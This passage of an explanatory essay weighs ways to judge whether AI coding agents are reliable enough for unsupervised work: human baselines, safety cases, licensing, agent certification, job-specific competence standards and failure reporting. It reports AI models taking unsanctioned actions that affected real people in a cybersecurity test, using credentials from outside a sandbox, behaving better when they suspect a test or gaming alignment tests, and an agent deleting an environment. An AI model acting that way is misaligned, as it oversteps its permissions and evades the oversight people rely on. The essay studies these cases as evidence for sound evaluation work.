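| Cybersecurity tests with suspected internet access, first search | 141,000 | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Transcripts flagged for signs of internet access | 9.2 million | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| All transcripts in the wider search | 481 million | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

Human reliability analysts would object to the last rate because the model probably had no opportunity to break into anything in most of those transcripts. The first rate is closer to a true error probability, though its count of opportunities was incomplete.

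In another test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards off. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. A company can't apply either this rate or the rate of one in 120 million to an agent that edits its billing program.

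A low rate per response can still mean a much higher rate per task. Anthropic also found that certain unwanted actions by a later model, Mythos 5.1, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, meaning single responses from the model. If a long task takes 200 completions, then at a rate of 0.01% per completion, up to 2% of such tasks could include one of these actions.

### Comparing a model with its predecessors

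When no human rate is available, evaluators often compare a new model with older ones. In November 2026, Anthropic published tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a program away from the rest of a computer. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

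That is a large improvement on Mythos 5, and *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also presents it as a comparison between models. None of these three rates describes people. Researchers could measure a human rate by giving contractors the same jobs, leaving a stray password within reach and counting how many used it. Some surely would, since people under deadline pressure do borrow colleagues' logins.

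A rate of 3.1% wouldn't be acceptable for unsupervised work even if the human rate were 5%. The scenarios are meant to give the model a chance to break out, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower, but an agent may do thousands of jobs a week.

Mythos 5.2's output also mentioned suspicions of being tested more often than the output of other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. A sample supports a conclusion about later work only if the model behaves the same way in both. If it behaves better when it suspects a test, running more tests makes the estimated failure rate more precise, but the estimate is still too low.

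### Arguing from evidence

A safety case, like the one Waymo uses before it releases a car, does not need a human baseline. The developer states a claim about risk, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. A reader can then reject one step without having to accept or reject the whole case.

One part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that any severe misalignment it has missed is very unlikely to affect all of a model's behaviour. It supports this last claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, a review of how it trained these models, and tests of the models themselves. It also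 argues that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe even if some misalignment had gone undetected. It lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

METR's reviewers agreed in October that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

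The reviewers' reason matters as much as their verdict, because an argument that the safeguards work might still hold for a new model, but an argument that an agent can't do much harm stops holding once its successor can. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) covers a different danger, that AI could speed up AI research itself. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

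Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders can yet verify claims of this kind. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and a model may do well on alignment tests because it learned to game them during training. If so, dividing the argument into steps makes the weak ones easier to find but doesn't strengthen them.

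A safety case for a billing agent would be much easier to check, because it would concern ordinary failures. The company might claim that the agent can't write to the live customer database, that monitoring finds wrong bills within a day, and that staff can reverse any bill for a month. An engineer can test the first claim by trying to write to the database from the agent's account. The company can test the second by planting 100 wrong bills. If the monitoring finds them all, it probably misses fewer than 3% of similar errors. Staff can test the third by reversing some bills. The company would have to repeat the relevant test whenever it changed the agent's access or the monitoring.

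### Deciding the loss in advance

A company can also start with the most it is willing to lose, then divide that by the number of tasks and the cost per fault to get the highest fault rate it can accept. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 changes a year, each fault costs $1,000, and the company will accept $50,000 a year in losses from ordinary faults. The highest acceptable rate is then 0.5%, and 600 changes without a fault would support a claim that the agent meets it.

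The same method shows when testing is impractical. If the company will accept one $500,000 loss every hundred years, the agent can cause at most one such loss per million changes. Showing that it meets this limit would take 3 million changes without such a loss, or 300 years of work.

Because the company can't show how often the agent makes severe errors, it must limit the cost of each one. Backups that the agent can't touch might reduce the cost of a deleted database from $500,000 to $5,000. An agent that issues refunds could have a limit of $50 per refund and $5,000 a day, and a clerk could read the list of refunds every morning. Even if every refund were wrong, the company would lose at most $5,000 before the clerk checked.

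A fixed limit on an agent's fault rate has two drawbacks. The company that sets it may be deciding how much loss its customers will bear. The limit can also be stricter than what people achieve, so a company that rejects an agent with a 3% fault rate may end up relying on developers whose rate is 5%. A human baseline is still useful for spotting the second problem.

### One model in a thousand companies

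An AI agent that matches the human error rate may still need supervision if its copies all make the same mistakes. Suppose a tax rule changes, and each of a thousand companies has a 1% chance of programming the new rule wrongly. If each relies on its own developers, about ten companies will get it wrong. If they all use one model, and every copy interprets the rule the same way, there is a 1% chance that all thousand get it wrong and a 99% chance that none do.

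The average is ten companies in both cases. Accountants and tax officials can correct ten wrong returns, but a thousand in the same month would overwhelm them.

Shared errors also reduce the evidence a trial provides. Suppose an agent processes 3,000 invoices without a mistake. If errors on different invoices were independent, the upper bound on its error rate would be 0.1%. But if the invoices come from 150 suppliers, each with its own layout, and the agent gets either all of a supplier's invoices right or all of them wrong, the trial amounts to 150 independent tests. The upper bound on the chance that it fails on a new supplier's invoices is then 2%.

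For narrow, repeated work such as data entry, companies can get good evidence on whether an agent can be left unsupervised by testing it and their own staff on the same documents. A company that handles 200,000 invoices a year would need to test both on roughly 16,000 of them, about a month's supply, to distinguish a clerical error rate of 0.5% from an agent's rate of 0.3%. It would also know how much a wrong payment costs.

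Shared errors are also easier to notice within a company, because they affect many cases. If a new invoice layout made the agent get 2% of all invoices wrong, a random check of 200 would find at least one mistake 98% of the time. The company could repeat this check every week, and the full comparison whenever the vendor changed the model.

This reply doesn't cover open-ended work, such as deciding how a billing program should treat annual customers, because the company would have few similar past decisions to count. It also doesn't protect the tax office, because even if each of the thousand companies had carefully tested its agent against its own staff before the rule changed, none of those tests would have included the new rule.

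## Could software work get a shared competence standard?

When a company tests an agent against its own staff, it also has to define what counts as a failure, and another company will define it differently. A shared competence standard would let them use each other's results. There are at least five ways to get one, and each has supporters or a working example. The table compares them on the four things that make a claim about a driver checkable.

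| Route to a standard | Defined task | Minimum standard | Exposure | Human failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License the people who build AI | No | For the builders, not the agent | No | No |
| Certify agents | The vendor or certifier chooses it | Mostly for safeguards and autonomy | No | No |
| Define competence for one job | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if people do the same job |
| Require reports of failures and of work done | Only if reports state the task | No | Yes | Only if companies also report on developers |
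| Let legislatures and courts decide | For specific practices | Yes | No | No |

### Licensing the people who build AI

Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, argues in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* that only licensed engineers should build commercial AI products. A federal board would decide what counts as AI engineering, including whether it covers compiling training data or testing a model. The board would examine applicants, set technical and ethical standards, and discipline engineers who broke them, revoking their licences if necessary. Research and open-source work would need no licence, just as laboratory research doesn't count as practising medicine.

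Sharma opens with the hundreds of AI tools that developers built to deal with COVID-19. One review of 731 models found only five that performed adequately in studies with a low risk of bias, and another judged none of 62 fit for clinical use. Sharma blames basic errors such as bad data and weak methods, and thinks engineers who could lose a licence would be more careful. That is plausible, but the reviewers found the problem by examining each tool, without needing to know whether its builders were competent.

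A licence would also help engineers refuse dangerous instructions from their employers, just as a hospital can't order a doctor to see twice as many patients if that would compromise patient care. Sharma also wants one person to answer for each product. After a walkway collapsed at a Kansas City hotel in 1981 and killed 114 people, the engineers' professional body held that the engineer whose seal approves a design is responsible for all of it. A similar rule for code would help when a developer starts an agent and approves its change, because that developer would answer for the whole change.

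In an interview that Fordham published in 2024, Sharma described three common objections to licensing software engineers: the field is too young to have standard practices, licensing would chill innovation, and licensing boards tend to restrict competition. ACM raised the first of these in 1999. Sharma replies that a professional standard of care can include several schools of thought if scientific evidence supports each. On innovation, Sharma would accept fewer products on the market as long as research stays free.

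Sharma considers the third objection the most serious. American cosmetologists need, on average, ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians, a difference that is hard to explain by the risk to the public. Sharma proposes filling half the board with people from outside the profession.

A licence that accepts several schools of thought, as in the reply to the first objection, gives a buyer no single level to compare an agent with. The licence would also certify the people who trained the model, while the buyer wants to know how often the agent breaks a billing program. Choi, quoted in a Jotwell review, calls harmful outcomes "an expected feature even of competent AI modeling work".

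### Doctors have a licence but no error rate

Sharma's model is medicine, where governments license doctors without publishing an error rate for "the human doctor", and patients still trust them. Software may therefore not need a human error rate either.

But a medical licence permits a person to practise. It follows years of supervised training, and afterwards hospitals review deaths, patients sue and boards investigate complaints. These safeguards have gaps, and Sharma cites a description of American state medical boards as "understaffed, overworked and poorly funded". Unlike a licensed doctor, a company that calls its AI system as good as a doctor or a developer is claiming to match another kind of practitioner, so it needs a figure for both the system and the people it is compared with.

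Medicine has such figures for narrow work. In the early 1990s New York State began publishing death rates for individual heart surgeons, adjusted for how ill their patients were. The operation is the defined task, the number of operations is the exposure, and the state's other heart surgeons are the comparison group.

Medicine also approves machines differently from people. According to Sharma, Britain's National Health Service approved an AI system that diagnoses eight common mental disorders with 93% accuracy, treating it as a medium-risk medical device. The NHS could approve it without deciding whether it was a competent psychiatrist. But the 93% is reported without the accuracy of the clinicians who would otherwise diagnose the same patients, so we can't tell whether the system is better than they are.

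### Certificates for agents

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy and propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would give the certifier a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The certifier would run private tests before issuing the certificate. The developer would need to renew it after giving the agent a new tool or moving it to a new environment.

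Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a success threshold, a user helps a little more in each round, at first only by approving or rejecting steps and later by giving advice, until the agent reaches the threshold.

The proposal doesn't specify a value for *T*, and an agent's level depends on it. Suppose an agent completes 82 of 100 tasks alone, 88 with a user who approves its steps and 93 with a user it can consult. If *T* is 90%, the agent is at level 3, where the user is a consultant. If *T* is 80%, the same agent is at level 5, where the user can only watch it or switch it off. A certifier could sensibly base *T* on how often people succeed at the same tasks, but the proposal doesn't include measuring that.

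Companies can already buy a different kind of certificate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI agents, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls in six areas, with yearly audits and quarterly technical retests. Gustafsson (2026) reports in *Lovable is now the first AI coding platform certified to AIUC-1* that Lovable received the certificate in July 2026, and presents it to customers as proof of security.

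AIUC-1 also covers reliability. The Cloud Security Alliance, which helped develop it, lists tests for hallucinations, meaning false output that a model presents as fact, and for unauthorised use of tools. Outside experts must run the hallucination tests at least every three months, according to myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*. Suppose a coding agent misreads a request and bills annual customers by the day. It could still pass both kinds of test, because it invented no facts and used only permitted tools. BSI, a British standards company that audits for the scheme, advertises the certificate as showing that agents are "reliable enough" for business use. A buyer would still need to ask how many errors that allows, and how many the buyer's own staff make.

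Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, also objects that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent and which of its tools the audit covers. The vendor also picks the auditor. AIUC writes the rules, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis.

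AIUC's founders answer that they lose money when a certified agent fails. This is a fair point, and it suggests that insurers could supply some of the missing data. An insurer that covers thousands of agents collects claims, and to set prices it has to find out how much work each agent does. Insurance claims have already provided one of the better comparisons between Waymo's cars and human drivers. But claims would leave out the small faults that companies repair at their own expense.

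The scheme's authority may also grow. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' institute that governs SOC 2 reports, announced a joint certification of the business risks of AI systems and agents.

Official standards bodies have concentrated on matters other than competence. The international standard ISO 42001 covers how a company manages its AI but, as Zeltser notes, not how an agent behaves. NIST, the American standards agency, launched a programme for agents in February 2026. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes work on industry standards and open protocols, and research into agents' security and identity. Reliable identification would help people count failures by showing which agent had made a change. But the announcement doesn't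 propose a test of how well an agent does a job.

### A standard for one job

British driving examiners turned their way of assessing learners into a list of behaviours to look for in a vehicle. Software developers could do something similar for a job they often repeat, such as updating dependencies, which are packages of other people's code that a program relies on. When a package's maintainers publish a new version, often to close a security hole, somebody has to switch the program to it and fix any code that the update breaks.

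A short competence standard for an agent that does this might look like the one below. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Standard |
|---|---|
| Scope | Move one existing package to a newer version from the same maintainers, in a web application whose automatic tests pass beforehand. The agent may edit the program and its list of packages, but not the tests. It hands the request back if the package's licence has changed or no compatible version exists. |
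| Unit of exposure | One update request, whether the agent finishes it or hands it back |
| Failure | Within 30 days of the merge, somebody reverts the update or repairs a fault it caused. Reviewers who don't know who made the update settle doubtful cases. |
| Human comparison | Developers who maintain these programs, use their normal tools and may merge updates without a second approval. A random draw decides whether a developer or the agent gets each request. |
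| Pass criteria | With 95% confidence, a failure rate less than two percentage points above the developers'. At most five percentage points more requests handed back than by the developers. No failures in 300 planted traps, such as a fake package whose name is one letter different from the real one. |

The random draw prevents a problem in the studies of pull requests, where people may have given agents the easier tasks. The limit on handing requests back stops the agent from choosing only easy tasks. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests are hard. Developers attempt all of them and fail on 9 of the 900 easy ones and 31 of the hard ones, which is 4% overall. An agent that attempts only the easy ones and fails on 18 has a failure rate of 2%. It appears to be twice as reliable as the developers, but they failed on only 1% of the same easy requests.

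The traps test for rare, serious mistakes that an ordinary sample would probably miss. If the agent passes all 300, its failure rate on such traps is probably below 1%.

If the agent and the developers both fail on 4% of updates, a study needs about 1,200 finished updates from each to have an 80% chance of showing that the agent's failure rate is within two percentage points of the developers'. A company with 20 requests a week would need more than two years to collect all 2,400. Fifty companies of that size could collect them in under three weeks and then wait 30 days for faults to appear. They could combine their results only if they used the same definitions, which is the main practical reason to have a shared standard.

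A pass would lapse when the vendor replaced the model or a company gave the agent new permissions. Until then, the vendor could claim that its agent updates dependencies in well-tested web applications about as reliably as the developers who maintain them. A buyer could check this claim, which is much narrower than "AI software engineer".

### Where the dependency standard stops working

Suppose a manager asks the agent to replace a package that its maintainers have abandoned. Four other packages might be reasonable choices, with differences in speed, cost and future maintenance. Reviewers could still count the faults that appeared within 30 days, but the damage from a poor choice might take two years to appear.

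Now suppose the manager asks for a program that depends less on outside packages. The request covers the whole program, and the best answer may be to leave the program as it is. A six-month project would count as one unit of exposure, and no company would pay a second team to do the same project for comparison. Reviewers would also have to agree on whether the result was good, and Im's two readers often couldn't agree even with a written policy.

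Software work is too varied for a single competence standard, but it could have several. Driving has separate tests for cars, lorries and motorcycles. DO-178C gives software makers and regulators an agreed minimum for one industry, aviation, though it sets no failure rate. Data entry, file conversion and dependency updates could have standards while open-ended work stayed under human review. These standards might cover only a small part of a developer's week.

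Passing a test would also not show that an agent has much of the judgment an employer expects of a person. Koopman's objection to driving tests for machines applies here. A developer who updates packages well probably also knows not to release an update on the morning the payroll runs, but an agent that updates them equally well may not.

Another doubt is that vendors could train their agents to pass the test. Learner drivers also practise for their test, but practising at junctions makes them better at handling junctions, whereas a model might learn features of the test that have nothing to do with the job.

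Dependency updates are fairly resistant to this, because maintainers constantly publish new versions and testers can use ones released after the model was trained. The test also consists mostly of real requests, so an agent that behaved better when it suspected a test would have few clues. The planted traps are more vulnerable, because a vendor could train its agent on every kind used before. Testers would have to keep inventing new ones.

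### Reporting failures and the work behind them

Crash reporting has produced failure rates for robotaxis without anyone agreeing on what a competent driver is. Its weakness is that American companies don't have to report their mileage, so a reporting rule for coding agents should require vendors to report both failures and the number of changes made. Otherwise a vendor whose agents deleted live data 10 times in a year would look safer than one whose agents did so 40 times, even if the first vendor's agents had made a twentieth as many changes.

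The reports would also need common categories. In comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, AIUC suggested classifying AI failures by their source, consequences, time to detection and the control that limited the loss. Sources include the model, the configuration, human oversight, and identity or access. For the AWS outage, which Amazon attributed to user error, a report using these categories could have recorded both the engineer's excessive permissions and the agent's decision to delete the environment.

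Collecting the data would be difficult because vendors and their customers would both have to report. A vendor's logs record how many changes its agents made, but its customers usually discover the failures. Companies that monitor their systems closely would also report more failures than careless ones. Even among injury crashes, about a third go unreported, and a software failure such as a wrong bill is much easier to overlook. Sharma points out that airlines were once as reluctant to share safety information as AI companies are today, and that aviation's professional associations now encourage them to share it.

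Human failure rates would be harder to get, because software development has no equivalent of police crash records and traffic surveys. If reporting covered only agents, a regulator could tell which agent was safest but not whether any of them was safer than a person. The regulator could require companies to report their developers' changes and failures in the same way. Few companies would welcome this, and changes that developers made without an agent would get harder to find each year.

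### Rules from legislatures and courts

Legislatures could set a minimum standard without waiting for data. As Lawfare explains, American negligence law holds all drivers to the same standard, from professional racers to newly licensed teenagers, and breaking a traffic safety law can by itself prove that a driver acted unreasonably. A statute could do the same for software by requiring, for example, that a company install an update on at least one computer before releasing it widely. Delta accuses CrowdStrike of skipping that test, and a court could easily find out whether a company had done it.

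Such rules suit practices that are easy to state and nearly everyone accepts. No instrument can measure whether a developer understood what a customer wanted, the way police can measure a car's speed to enforce a speed limit.

Statutes also go out of date. Sharma describes how American state legislatures wrote medical guidelines into law, after which patients could not challenge an outdated guideline as substandard care. A law requiring a person to read every line of code before release might have seemed sensible in 2020, but it could now force reviewers to spend time on harmless changes and leave them less time for dangerous ones.

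Legislators can avoid this by leaving the details to others, who then have to write the standard. Choi observed in 2024 that the European Union's AI Act had given that task to private standards organisations, which had not yet written the detailed obligations.

Courts could instead compare an AI system's conduct with a person's, as some legal scholars suggest. A jury could probably use common sense to judge a single dramatic mistake, such as deleting a live database during a code freeze. But to judge a 3% fault rate, it would need comparable figures for human developers, which are missing. A statute would give courts that evidence if it required companies to count changes and failures for both developers and agents. If it only required "competent" software, each jury would have to decide what "competent" meant.
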